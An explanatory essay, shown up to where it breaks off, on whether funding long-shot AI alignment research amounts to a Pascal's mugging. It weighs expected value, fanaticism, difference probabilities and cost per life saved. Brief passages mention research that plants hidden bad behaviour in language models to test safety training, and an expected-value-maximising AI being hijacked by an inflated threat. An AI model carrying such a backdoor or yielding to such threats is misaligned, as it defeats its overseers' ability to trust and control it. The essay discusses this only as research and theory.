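# Long-shot alignment research bets and Pascalian fanaticism

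## The question and the concepts it needs

Some philanthropic funders pay for research on artificial intelligence (AI) alignment that they expect to fail. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. The funders reason that a success could help avert a catastrophe, and that even a small chance of averting one is worth a good deal of money. Critics reply that such reasoning can justify almost anything. They compare it to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger persuades someone to hand over their wallet by promising a payoff vast enough to outweigh the tiny probability that he will deliver it.

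Funding for AI safety is large and growing. AlgorithmWatch, a German advocacy organisation, put the American funder Open Philanthropy's grants for alignment-focused safety research at $336 million in 2025. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for the same funder's AI teams, dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years. AlgorithmWatch objects that the attention paid to superintelligence crowds out democratic governance and corporate accountability, a complaint that has little to do with probabilities.

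### What the funders are betting on

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million for technical work on AI safety. The funder's central worry was that AI systems might pursue goals nobody gave them and harm people in the process. Much of the research it wanted was incremental. For example, a team might plant a hidden bad behaviour in a language model and then check whether standard safety training removes it. Such a project can produce a usable result in a year or two, whether or not the larger problem is solved.

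A research agenda is a programme of work based on one proposed route to alignment. The ambitious ones aim to align systems far more capable than people. Open Philanthropy expected many existing techniques to break down on such systems, because they depend on the AI being unable to outsmart its overseers. Its 2025 call for proposals therefore included a category for "new moonshots" in aligning superintelligence, though it said it would hold these proposals to a high bar.

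In the 2010s, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, had an agenda of the ambitious kind, which it called highly reliable agent design. Its researchers wanted a complete mathematical account of how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions. They feared that without one, engineers would make many mistakes in designing an advanced AI, and that even minor mistakes could be catastrophic.

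Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, assessed the agenda in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017). He found no case in which such a theory had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system, and noted that few AI researchers had taken up the idea. He estimated that a mature version would have about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if little other alignment research took place. He then cut the figure to about 10%, because he thought other methods, chiefly training systems on human reasoning and feedback, would probably leave the agenda with little to add. The 10% estimate assumed that the work would reach maturity, so the chance of a useful result from any one grant was lower. Dewey still wanted to fund some of the work, because hardly anyone else would and because continuing it might show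 that the agenda mattered more than it seemed to.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 and another $3.75 million over three years in October 2017. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, the main reason for the increase was a very positive review by a well-regarded machine-learning researcher of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical, given the balance of its advisers' opinions, but thought the case for a "nontrivial chance" of extreme value had become more robust. It gave MIRI about $2.7 million more in 2019 and about $7.7 million in 2020.

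### Expected value and hits-based giving

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that by then it had been funding AI safety for a decade and had helped its founding donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, give away more than $4 billion. It defends grants like the one to MIRI by appealing to expected value, the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

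Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* compares two grants of $1 million. One would certainly prevent exactly 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90% chance of accomplishing nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. The expected value of the risky grant is (0.9 × 0) + (0.1 × 5,000), or 500 deaths prevented, the same as the sure one, and Coefficient Giving regards the two as equally promising. The sure grant is a safe bet, an option nearly certain to do a modest amount of good. A long shot is an option with a small chance of a very large benefit, and otherwise little or none.

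The comparison is easiest to accept for a funder that makes many such grants. If it made a hundred risky grants with independent outcomes, it could expect about ten successes and about 50,000 deaths prevented, which is what a hundred sure grants would achieve. A bet on averting one particular catastrophe can't be repeated like this. Expected value treats both cases the same way because it ignores how often a bet is repeated.

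People also don't measure the probabilities in such a case by counting, since nobody has run MIRI's agenda a thousand times to see how often it helps. Dewey's 10% was a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.1 that an agenda will work thinks success is as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. Two well-informed people can hold very different credences about the same agenda, and MIRI's own researchers were much more hopeful than Dewey.

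The funder's policy goes back to a 2016 essay, in which Open Philanthropy said it was open to funding work "more than 90% likely to fail" if the overall expected value was high enough. It suspected that giving was a "hits business", in which a few enormous successes make up for many failures. Its best evidence was historical. The Rockefeller Foundation had funded the agricultural research that led to the Green Revolution, which many credit with saving over a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick had been, by one historian's account, the sole funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Open Philanthropy conceded in a footnote that the sample might suffer from survivorship bias, since nobody had counted the failed projects behind each success. It also argued that philanthropists are freer than companies or governments to back ideas that most people find odd.

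Under the policy described in the essay, Open Philanthropy would not require strong evidence, a high probability of success, or the agreement of most experts before funding a project. It accepted that outsiders would often think it overconfident and underinformed, and that they would sometimes be right. It did ask for deep knowledge of the field, and an estimate of how much good a project could do at best and how much harm at worst.

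Coefficient Giving has since rewritten the essay, keeping the principle but showing less enthusiasm for long odds. The new version still includes the two grants of $1 million, the Green Revolution and the pill, but it omits the sentence about work more than 90% likely to fail. Coefficient Giving now expects some grants to have no impact, many to do about as well as forecast, and a few to account for a disproportionate share of the good. It also suspects that its models and intuitions are too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, and counts this as a practical reason to prefer safer grants even when a risky one looks better on paper.

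### Pascal's mugging

The name comes from Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician who argued that a person should wager on God's existence because the possible reward is infinite. Many philosophers reject the wager because arithmetic breaks down with infinite values. *Pascal’s mugging*, on the EA Forum (a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good), explains that every quantity in the mugging is finite, so solving the paradoxes of infinity would not solve the puzzle.

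Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, posed the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. A single arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3^3 is 27. Each additional arrow repeats the previous operation, so 3^^3 is 3 to the power 27, about 7.6 trillion. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents made of about 7.6 trillion threes, and the stranger's number, with four arrows, is far larger.

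Yudkowsky was thinking about how to build a reasoning machine. A standard way to formalise Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, is to assign lower probabilities to hypotheses that need longer computer programs to generate them. But a short program can generate a very large number, so the stranger can enlarge the threat enormously while making the story only slightly more complicated. The stakes then grow far faster than the probability shrinks. Yudkowsky imagined a probability written as a decimal point, then as many zeros as the Bible has letters, then a 1. Multiplying 3^^^^3 by that probability still leaves, for practical purposes, 3^^^^3. An AI that maximised expected value using such probabilities would let the threat override everything else it cared about. Yudkowsky would not have paid the stranger, but admitted he could not satisfactorily explain why.

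The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the puzzle into a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging* (2009). A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal to hand over his wallet tonight in return for double its contents tomorrow. Pascal declines. The mugger raises the offer to ten times the contents, and Pascal declines again, putting the chance that the mugger will keep the promise at perhaps 1 in 1,000. The wallet holds 10 livres, so a 1-in-1,000 chance of 100 livres is worth a tenth of a livre. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the contents, which at the same odds would be worth 20 livres, twice what Pascal would give up. But Pascal doubts that the mugger has 20,000 livres, and thinks the larger promise is much less likely to come true.

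The mugger then offers happy days of life instead of money. He claims to be an "Operator of the Seventh Dimension" who can grant any finite number of them. Pascal finds this absurd but will not call it impossible, and under questioning he settles on a credence of 1 in 10 quadrillion (a 1 followed by 16 zeros) that the mugger has such powers and will use them to keep any promise he makes. They agree that the 10 livres are worth one happy day. A promise of 10 quadrillion days would then have an expected value of exactly one day, and Pascal would gain nothing on average by accepting. The mugger, who knows Pascal's credence, promises 1,000 quadrillion days instead. The expected value is now 100 days in exchange for money worth one, and Pascal, who can find no flaw in the mathematics, hands over the wallet.

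The last step causes the problem. Pascal has stated one credence for every promise, "however extravagantly generous", so the mugger can make up for any improbability by adding zeros to his promise. Had Pascal said 1 in 10 quintillion, the mugger would have promised a thousand times more. Pascal has also told him that two extra happy days are twice as good as one, however many there are already, and that he does not believe in risk aversion. Many proposed solutions to the mugging deny one of these commitments.

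### Fanaticism

Pascal loses his wallet because he accepts what decision theorists call fanaticism, the view that any chance of a good outcome, however small, can be better than a sure good if the stakes are large enough. Anyone who always follows expected value and sets no upper limit on how good an outcome can be is a fanatic in this sense, however calm they are.

The essay *Tiny probabilities of great value* uses a sequence of charities to show how reasonable-looking bets can lead to fanatical ones. Charity A saves one life for certain. Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives, an expected 10 lives, and plenty of people would choose it over A. Charity C has a 0.1% chance of saving 10,000, which is also an expected 10. The chances keep shrinking and the prizes keep growing until Charity Z, which has a 1 in 10^26 chance of saving 10^27 lives. In expected value, Z beats A by the same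 margin as B does. But choosing Z means letting one person die for a chance that will almost certainly come to nothing. Many people find that intolerable, although philosophers have formal arguments that rejecting fanaticism also leads to serious problems.

Alignment funders use the arithmetic that leads from A to B, and their critics suspect that they have already gone some way towards Z. The journalist Tom Chivers found AI a plausible threat to human existence, but told an interviewer in 2021 that it still felt like being in a Pascal's mugging. In the philosopher Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), the mugger wants a pint in a pub. Instead of making claims about the Seventh Dimension, this mugger relies on plausible facts about humanity's long future and on realistic, if minute, credences about how everyday actions might affect it. Defenders often answer that AI catastrophe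 is not at all improbable. Elliott Thornley's *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (2026) rejects both that answer and the critics' charge.

Suppose, with purely illustrative figures, that a funder can spend $20 million on an alignment agenda with a 5% chance of technical success. If it succeeds, there is a 20% chance that the result is ready in time and developers use it. If they do, there is a 10% chance that it prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. Together, these give the grant a 1-in-1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. At $3,500 per life, the same $20 million would almost certainly save about 5,700 lives.

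Whether the funder may reasonably choose the agenda depends on three questions. The first is what separates a long shot worth taking from a Pascal's mugging, and which of the two a 1 in 1,000 chance is. The second is how anyone could justify a figure like 5% or 20% for a programme that has no precedent. The third is whether a more cautious rule than maximising expected value would exclude the grant.

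## What separates a long shot from a Pascal's mugging

In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, Thornley argues that p(doom), the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction, isn't enough to determine whether a bet on AI safety is a Pascal's mugging. Thornley imagines that God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads or to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for a passerby's wallet. The passerby puts the chance that the stranger can do it at 1 in a "bajillion". The stranger answers that the coin will decide the fates of 10 bajillion people, and that his offer can't be a Pascal's mugging anyway, because the chance of everyone going to hell is 50%.

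The stranger's figure is correct, but it gives the wallet's owner no reason to pay. The chance of hell is about 50% whether or not he pays, and paying changes it by something like 1 in a bajillion. The number that matters is the difference probability, the chance that an action changes the final outcome.

Some defenders of AI safety work reply much as the stranger does. According to *AI Risk Is Not a Pascal's Wager*, people in the field put the chance of human extinction within a decade at 10%, 20% or 50%, and sometimes at 99%, and even 10% is an ordinary probability of the kind everyone reasons about. That is a fair answer to a critic who finds the danger itself far-fetched. It also carries some weight in debates about government policy, because a government could plausibly cut a large risk by a large amount, but it doesn't help a funder decide on a single grant.

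### From technical success to making a difference

A research agenda can have a respectable chance of achieving its technical goal and still be a Pascal's mugging. A sound result may arrive too late, developers may ignore it, or the catastrophe it guards against might not have happened anyway.

The illustrative $20 million grant has a 5% chance of success. If it succeeds, there is a 20% chance that developers get the result in time and use it, and then a 10% chance that it prevents a catastrophe. The grant's probability of making a difference is therefore 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. A funder who described it as having a 5% chance of preventing an AI catastrophe would overstate its chances by a factor of 50.

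The overall level of risk does matter to this calculation, because it limits the last factor. Research can't prevent a catastrophe that wasn't going to happen. *AI Risk Is Not a Pascal's Wager* tentatively puts the risk of extinction within ten years at 1%. Someone who puts the overall risk that low would have to cut the 10% to about 1%, and the grant's chance of making a difference would then be at most 1 in 10,000. But a high limit is little evidence that the true figure is high. In Thornley's story, the limit is 50% and the true figure is almost zero.

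Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, made a similar estimate in 2015 for a team of five safety researchers working until retirement. He assumed a 10% chance that humanity would create a superintelligence within 100 years, and a 30% chance that harder and earlier work could solve the safety problem. He also assumed the team would raise the odds of solving it by 1% of that 30%. Multiplying the three gives a 0.03% chance, or about 1 in 3,300 for the team and 1 in 17,000 for each member. As a check on the 1%, he noted that five people would have increased the total effort at the time by a fifth. He thought it quite reasonable to find his numbers over-optimistic, but he wanted critics to argue about the numbers instead of dismissing the work as a Pascal's mugging.

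One of Wiblin's inputs now looks too high and another too low. Five extra researchers would now be a much smaller share of the field, so they would probably move the odds by much less than 1%. But the people quoted in *AI Risk Is Not a Pascal's Wager* put the chance of extinction within a decade at least as high as the chance he gave of a superintelligence being created within a century.

A similar check applies to the illustrative grant. The $336 million that AlgorithmWatch attributes to Open Philanthropy's alignment grants in 2025 would pay for about 17 grants of $20 million. If each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, one year's giving would lower the risk by about 1.7 percentage points. Someone who thinks the risk is 20% could find that optimistic but possible, while someone who thinks it is 1% has to reject it, because the reduction would be larger than the total risk.

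Thornley believes that even individuals have a high enough chance of averting doom, because almost everyone is within about four acquaintances of a president or the head of an AI company. This is weak support because people who want the opposite outcome are just as well connected, and a short chain of acquaintances doesn't show how often a message passed along it changes a decision.

### How small the probability is

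People act on tiny probabilities all the time, so a tiny probability doesn't seem enough to make a bet a Pascal's mugging. "Most* small probabilities aren't pascalian" (Lewis 2022) collects examples. An airliner's engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and fewer than one flight in a million ends in a fatal crash caused by engine failure. Manufacturers still design airliners to fly and land on one engine. Pilots rehearse engine failures in simulators and plan how they would respond to one before every take-off. Each of these precautions almost certainly makes no difference on any given flight. Astronomers also track asteroids, although the chance of a "planet killer" striking the Earth is only about 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million per century.

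Lewis, who works on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential), proposes that nobody should call a probability of 1 in a million or higher Pascalian. He intends this as a cautious benchmark and leaves open whether different rules apply at something like 1 in 10^60. The illustrative grant's probability of 1 in 1,000 is a thousand times higher than the benchmark.

The examples don't all support the grant equally well. Airlines run millions of flights, so a precaution that helps once in a million flights will save lives fairly predictably. There are about ten deaths per billion miles driven, and going without a seat belt roughly doubles the risk, so a seat belt saves its wearer's life about once in a million drives of 100 miles. In a country with millions of drivers, seat belts also save lives predictably. Nobody can predict the result of a single alignment grant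 with that confidence, so asteroid defence is a better comparison.

Voting is another one-off bet. Gelman (2008), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, estimated that the average American voter had a 1-in-60-million chance of deciding that year's presidential election. This is far below Lewis's benchmark, yet few people think voters are being mugged. Many people vote out of duty or to show support, and would do so even if their vote could never be decisive, so their voting is poor evidence that they accept long odds. But the example does show that someone who cares about the whole electorate can have a coherent reason to vote at those odds, because a better government benefits everyone in the country.

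The size of a probability also depends on whether one considers a single action or a series of them. Lewis estimates that crossing a road without looking adds about an 8-in-a-million risk of serious injury. Someone who considered each crossing separately might not bother to look both ways. By the same rough estimate, one careless crossing a day for sixty years would bring the risk to about one in six.

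The psychologist Paul Meehl argued that a probability below 1 in 10,000 was too small to matter in deciding whether to vote. In *A new argument for estimating the probability* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman replied that 1 in a million and 1 in a billion differ greatly once multiplied by a very large number. So a small probability of making a difference doesn't make a bet a mugging, though a large one is a good defence against that charge if the estimate is right.

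### Whether the payoff can grow on request

Bostrom's mugger succeeds because Pascal commits to a credence before hearing the prize. In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan (2023) rewrite the dialogue with a more careful Pascal. Instead of giving a single probability before he hears the promise, he gives a formula in which the chance of receiving x days of bliss is 1 / [1,000,000 × (x + 1,000)]. This chance falls fast enough as the prize grows that no promise has an expected value of more than a millionth of a day of bliss.

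The mugger then brings out his Boss, who assures Pascal that whenever the mugger promises x days, 2^x of his colleagues silently promise the same. If Pascal applies his formula to each of them, the expected value again grows without limit. He could choose a formula in which the probability falls faster, but the mugger could then make a bigger claim. Each new formula would be ad hoc, since Pascal would adopt it only to keep his wallet.

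In both versions the mugger can raise the stakes, and with them the expected value, by adding a few words without producing any evidence. In an election, by contrast, doubling the electorate doubles the number of people who benefit from a good result but roughly halves each voter's chance of deciding it. In asteroid defence, the number of people there are to save limits the stakes.

*Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026), which discusses whether physics experiments could endanger the world, recommends a precaution that would stop Bostrom's mugger. People should not be swayed by a large expected value unless they can put an upper bound on the impact and a lower bound on the probability. They should also look for other hypotheses whose probability multiplied by impact is just as large.

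The payoff of an alignment grant has a natural upper bound if the funder counts only people alive today. Some advocates also count everyone who might live over the next billion years, or who might one day settle other planets. The payoff then grows by many orders of magnitude, although nobody has learned anything new about the research. A case for the grant that succeeds only after this step is uncomfortably like the mugger's. A reader commenting on *AI Risk Is Not a Pascal's Wager* adds that the vast future is itself improbable, and becomes less likely as the probability of extinction rises.

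### What supports the number

No American presidential election has ever come down to a single vote, but political scientists can estimate how likely that is. *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2012) used state-by-state forecasts from the week before the 2008 election. It multiplied the chance that a voter's state would be necessary for victory by the chance that the state would be tied if it were necessary. The result was about 1 in 10 million in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado. *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred* gives a similar figure for close national elections such as 1992, though it varies tenfold among states.

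The philosopher Toby Ord found a way to put a lower bound on a voter's chance of being decisive with almost no data. *Casting the Decisive Vote* starts from a curve showing how likely a candidate is to get each possible share of the vote. If the curve has a single peak, then on at least one side of the 50% mark it never falls as it approaches the middle. The total probability on that side is at least p, the underdog's chance of winning. The curve's height at the middle is at least what it would be if that probability were spread evenly over the n/2 possible results on that side, where n is the number of other voters. So a tie has a probability of at least 2p/n. If the underdog has a 10% chance of winning, each voter's chance of being decisive is at least 1 in 5n.

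Without this kind of support, a calculation can go badly wrong. A different model treats each voter as a coin with the same slight bias towards one candidate, and puts the chance of a decisive vote in a presidential election at about 1 in 10^2,659. According to *Casting the Decisive Vote*, events that should not happen in the lifetime of the universe under this model have already happened. For example, in 1985 one more vote in a single province would have decided control of the upper house in the Australian state of Victoria, which had about 2.5 million voters. The model wrongly assumes that we already know almost exactly how the population leans.

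Estimates that rest on polls differ much less. Neyman (2024), in *The value of a vote in the 2024 presidential election*, put the chance that one extra vote in Pennsylvania would decide the result at about 1 in 3 million. A reader who built a separate model got 1 in 874,000. Neyman's estimate a week before the election was about 1 in a million. These figures still rest on assumptions. A commenter on Gelman's post pointed out that anyone who learned that foreign agents had rigged the voting machines should lower the estimate to zero.

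The main objection to using a benchmark like Lewis's on its own is that a tiny probability doesn't by itself make a bet foolish. If the electorate grew to a billion, or a trillion, a voter's chance would fall far below 1 in a million, but voting wouldn't become any sillier, because the number of people who stood to benefit would grow in step. The same holds for an asteroid programme with a 1-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction, if good astronomical records supported the figure. The 1 in 10 quadrillion in Bostrom's story is suspect because Pascal invented it on the spot. If the true figure were 1 in 1,000 quadrillion, the mugger's offer of 1,000 quadrillion days would only break even, and Pascal has no way to know which figure is right. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues the story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for this sort of mistake.

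Cancer research falls between elections and muggings in how well the odds can be estimated. No formula gives the chance that one laboratory will find a better treatment, but researchers find some every year, so funders can count successes and failures. An alignment agenda with no precedent has no such record. Its supporters can give reasons for each step of the calculation, and other people can dispute those reasons with evidence, which Pascal could not do with the mugger's claim. But the 5%, 20% and 10% are still judgements and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

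### Stories that point the other way

A well-known objection to Pascal's original wager is that other gods are possible, including one who punishes believers and rewards doubters, so the mere possibility of a reward for faith doesn't settle what to believe. Hiller and Hasan apply the same idea to the mugging. A second stranger might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss for refusing the mugger, and Pascal has no reason to think this less likely than the mugger keeping his word. He had overlooked this possibility only because the mugger didn't mention it.

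Hiller and Hasan would ignore a small probability only when the alternative offers an equal chance of the same payoff. In their examples, Pascal thinks a drive in his car could very slightly improve the climate but is more likely to harm it, so he takes the harm into account. He also backs away from the mugger, because distance lowers his chance of getting knocked out, however small that chance is at any given instant.

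By this test, voting is a mugging only for someone who has no idea which candidate is better. Seat belts and cockpit drills pass easily, because crash records show that they help. Cancer research or asteroid tracking could conceivably do as much harm as good, but there is far less evidence for the harm than for the good.

In *Pascal's Mugging and AI Safety*, the programmer Bram Cohen thinks that the gloomiest predictions about AI fail the test. He means the belief that AI will inevitably end in disaster and that any work on it only brings the disaster closer. He finds it just as plausible that AI will bring about utopia, or that safety research could delay the disaster by decades or centuries. His argument doesn't count against the illustrative grant, since one of his alternatives is that alignment research helps. He favours such research when people do it while building AI. A harder objection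 is that alignment research might itself make a catastrophe more likely, in which case that chance has to be subtracted from the difference probability.

### Who gains from being believed

The mugger's attempt to get Pascal's wallet seems like a good reason to distrust him, and Hiller and Hasan use Bayes' rule to show why. Let S be the claim that the mugger has superpowers and M the fact that he is trying to mug Pascal. The odds on S after seeing M are the old odds multiplied by P(M given S) ÷ P(M given not S). Someone who could grant quadrillions of days of bliss has little need for 10 livres, so this ratio is well below 1. If it were, for illustration, one thousandth, Pascal's probability for S would fall from 1 in 10 quadrillion to about 1 in 10 quintillion. A large enough increase in the promised reward would still offset this drop.

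Cohen objects to the policy of paying strangers who claim to be stranded aliens. If everyone on a planet followed it, con artists would soon absorb the whole economy. He would gladly help a real alien, but he would ask for evidence first, because money lost to a fraud can't help an alien who arrives later.

Most honest claims also come from people who stand to gain. Candidates want votes, cancer charities want donations, asteroid trackers need budgets, alignment researchers need salaries, and grantmakers need something to fund. Some warnings about AI come from the people building it, who might be expected to play down the danger. Sceptics suspect them of seeking regulation that favours their own companies. A claimant's interest gives a funder a reason to look for independent evidence, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

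### The mugger in the pub

*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* is the hardest case, because Balfour removes most of what makes Bostrom's mugging absurd. The mugger gives Pascal published research on the long-term future. The Earth should remain habitable for about a billion years, which allows for about 10 quadrillion lives if a billion people are alive at any time. He then claims that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will end humanity. He adds that the brewery that makes Pascal's beer also develops vaccines and needs £2 to keep its electricity on. Buying the mugger a pint would provide the £2.

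Pascal thinks there is a 1 in a billion chance that the plague is real and, if it is, a 1 in a million chance that the story about the brewery is true. The combined probability is 1 in a quadrillion, so a chance to save 10 quadrillion lives is worth ten lives in expectation. Pascal objects that humanity has a 99% chance of going extinct later anyway. That reduces the pint's expected value to a tenth of a life, or about 2,000 days at the mugger's rate of 20,000 days per life (the dialogue mistakenly says 200 days), and Pascal still buys it.

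The stakes come from academic work, so the mugger can't inflate them at will. The probability is a billion times below Lewis's benchmark, but a well-supported probability could be that low too. Pascal's two credences are the weak point, because he supplies them under questioning and without evidence. At $3,500 per life, £2 given to a good charity saves about 0.0007 of a life. If Pascal's combined credence is about 150 times too high, giving to the charity does more expected good, and he has no way of telling 1 in a quadrillion from 1 in 150 quadrillion. He could get evidence by telephoning the brewery. The story would become much more credible if he found a vaccine laboratory with an unpaid electricity bill, and would lose almost all credibility if he found an ordinary brewery.

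Balfour's mugger then gives a case with no claimant. Pascal must choose between two shops. The road to one passes an important diplomatic building, so he might crash into an envoy and wreck a treaty that would have prevented a nuclear war. Pascal invents a reason to choose that shop anyway. It has calming blue packaging, and his custom might help keep it open for a future leader who would otherwise shop among bright orange packaging and make a rash decision. He proposes to treat the two risks as equal and shop where he likes. The mugger replies that they are very unlikely to be exactly equal, and that with so much at stake the slightest difference should decide the matter.

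Hiller and Hasan believe that at least some of the risks in Balfour's dialogue balance out, but they leave the argument for another occasion. In their view, the risks have to balance given what the chooser knows. Pascal may suspect that one shop is slightly more dangerous for humanity, but he can't tell which, so the suspicion gives him no reason to prefer either. The mugger could insist that a careful enough reasoner would always find some tiny reason to favour one option. If that is right, an expected-value maximiser who puts no limit on the stakes would have to plan every shopping trip around the risk of human extinction, and Balfour's dialogue counts against that theory.

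The table compares the main cases.

| Case | Difference probability | Can the payoff grow on request? | What supports the number? | Equally good stories the other way? | Does the claimant gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote in the 2008 US election | About 1 in 60 million on average | No | Polls and past elections | Only if the voter can't rank the candidates | Yes |
| Seat belt on a 100-mile drive | About 1 in a million | No | Crash statistics | No | Hardly |
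| Precautions against engine failure, per flight | Under 1 in a million | No | Engine and accident records | No | Hardly |
| Cancer research | Varies by laboratory | No | Past discoveries | No | Yes |
| Asteroid defence | At most about 1 in a million per century | Not without counting future people | Astronomical records | No | Yes |
| Bostrom's mugger | 1 in 10 quadrillion | Yes | Nothing | Yes | Yes |
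| Mugger in the pub | 1 in a quadrillion | No | A story nobody has checked | Disputed | Yes |
| Choice of shop | Minute | No | Stories alone | Disputed | There is no claimant |
| Illustrative alignment grant | 1 in 1,000 | Only by counting future people | Reasoned guesses | Disputed | Yes |

It is reasonable to refuse a bet as a Pascal's mugging if its promoter can enlarge the payoff without new evidence, if the promoter's story is the only support for the probability, or if equally good stories favour refusing. A tiny probability means that small mistakes will matter a great deal, and a claimant who stands to gain is a reason to check the claim, but neither is enough to make a bet a mugging.

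By these standards the illustrative grant is a long shot, as long as its case doesn't depend on enlarging the payoff and the research is more likely to help than to harm. Its probabilities are weakly supported, but they have a lot of room for error. If all three were ten times too high, the difference probability would be 0.005 × 0.02 × 0.01, or 1 in a million, which is Lewis's benchmark. The grant would then be a thousand times less valuable than it looked, and the $20 million might well do more good elsewhere.

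## Whether the bets pay off counting only people alive today

Whether the $20 million would do more good elsewhere depends partly on whose lives the funder counts. The case for the grant looks most like Pascal's mugging when it relies on counting everyone who might live in the far future, but a funder can leave those people out. About 8 billion people are alive today, and preventing a catastrophe that would kill them all would be an enormous benefit on almost any moral view.

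If those 8 billion lives are enough to justify the grant, one source of fanaticism disappears, because the payoff has a ceiling. Below a certain probability the grant is worth less than the safe bet, and imagining a larger future can't change that. With 8 billion lives at stake, the 1-in-a-quadrillion chance offered by the mugger in the pub is worth 0.000008 of a life, and £2 given to a good charity does nearly 90 times as much good.

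### The break-even probability

GiveWell is an American organisation that looks for charities that save or improve the most lives per dollar. Its *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025, lists four costs per life saved: $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for preventive malaria medicine, $4,500 for cash payments to parents in northern Nigeria who vaccinate their infants, and $5,500 for mosquito nets. All four are averages for grants from 2022 to 2024. The illustrative safe bet uses the lowest cost, which makes the test slightly harder for the alignment grant to pass.

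At $3,500 per life, $20 million saves about 5,700 people. If p is the probability that the alignment grant makes the difference, the grant saves p × 8 billion lives in expectation. It therefore saves more lives in expectation when p is greater than 5,700 ÷ 8 billion, or about 1 in 1.4 million. At the cost per life saved with mosquito nets, the break-even probability would be about 1 in 2.2 million.

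This is close to Lewis's benchmark of 1 in a million. A $20 million grant that clearly beats the safe bet on present lives therefore also meets his benchmark. But the match depends on the size of the grant, since a donor with $20,000 would break even at 1 in 1.4 billion.

The illustrative grant has a 1-in-1,000 chance of saving the roughly 8 billion people alive today, so it saves 8 million lives in expectation, at $2.50 each. Even the pessimistic version, with a 1-in-a-million chance, would save 8,000 in expectation and pass the test.

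Published estimates of what money can achieve are much lower. In 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* (2017), Benjamin Todd made a rough estimate, finding it plausible that $100 billion could cut the risk of extinction over the next century by more than one percentage point. He assumed a population of 10 billion, which gave a cost of $1,000 per life. With 8 billion people, a one-point cut saves 80 million expected lives at $1,250 each. The $20 million is one 5,000th of the total, so it buys a 1-in-500,000 chance of preventing extinction, or 16,000 expected lives. That is nearly three times what the safe bet achieves. Todd called his estimate "more of an informed guess" and considered GiveWell's figures far more solid.

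In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen (2023) wanted to show that spending on AI safety has a non-negligible chance of preventing extinction even on cautious assumptions. According to a summary of the paper on the EA Forum, she assumed a 0.1% risk of extinction from AI in the next 100 years, and that $1 billion would remove only a hundredth of that risk, a reduction of 1 in 100,000. A $20 million grant buys a fiftieth of that reduction, or a 1 in 5 million chance of preventing extinction. That saves an expected 1,600 lives at $12,500 each, so on these figures the safe bet is easily better.

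Kosonen's result depends heavily on the assumed 0.1% risk. The summary gives a median expert estimate of 5%, and using that figure with everything else unchanged raises the benefit to 80,000 lives, at $250 each. If $1 billion does remove a hundredth of the risk, the grant breaks even at a total risk of about 0.36%.

The forecaster Eli Lifland made another calculation in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, starting from an older 80,000 Hours estimate that an extra $100 million a year could cut AI risk by 1%. Lifland assumed that 30 years of this spending would cut a total risk of 10% by a relative 1%, to 9.9%. The cost is then $3 billion ÷ (8 billion × 0.1 × 0.01), or $375 per life.

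| Estimate | Chance that $20 million makes the difference | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative grant | 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | $2.50 |
| Lifland | 1 in 150,000 | About 53,000 | $375 |
| Todd | 1 in 500,000 | 16,000 | $1,250 |
| Safe bet (break-even) | 1 in 1.4 million | About 5,700 | $3,500 |
| Kosonen | 1 in 5 million | 1,600 | $12,500 |

The published estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point, so the answer depends on which of them a funder believes. They are also easy to misread. Lifland's post lists a cost of $125 to $1,250 per life for preventing existential risks in general, but a commenter pointed out that this range came from a proposed funding threshold. A threshold is what a funder would be willing to pay, and there may be no grants that meet it.

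The illustrative grant is 500 times as cost-effective as Todd's estimate. If every $20 million did as well, $100 billion would pay for 5,000 such grants and cut the risk by 500 percentage points, which is impossible. A 1-in-1,000 chance could be right for a few exceptional grants. Anyone who claims it for a particular agenda has to explain why that agenda is so much better than the usual use of the money.

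### What a government would pay

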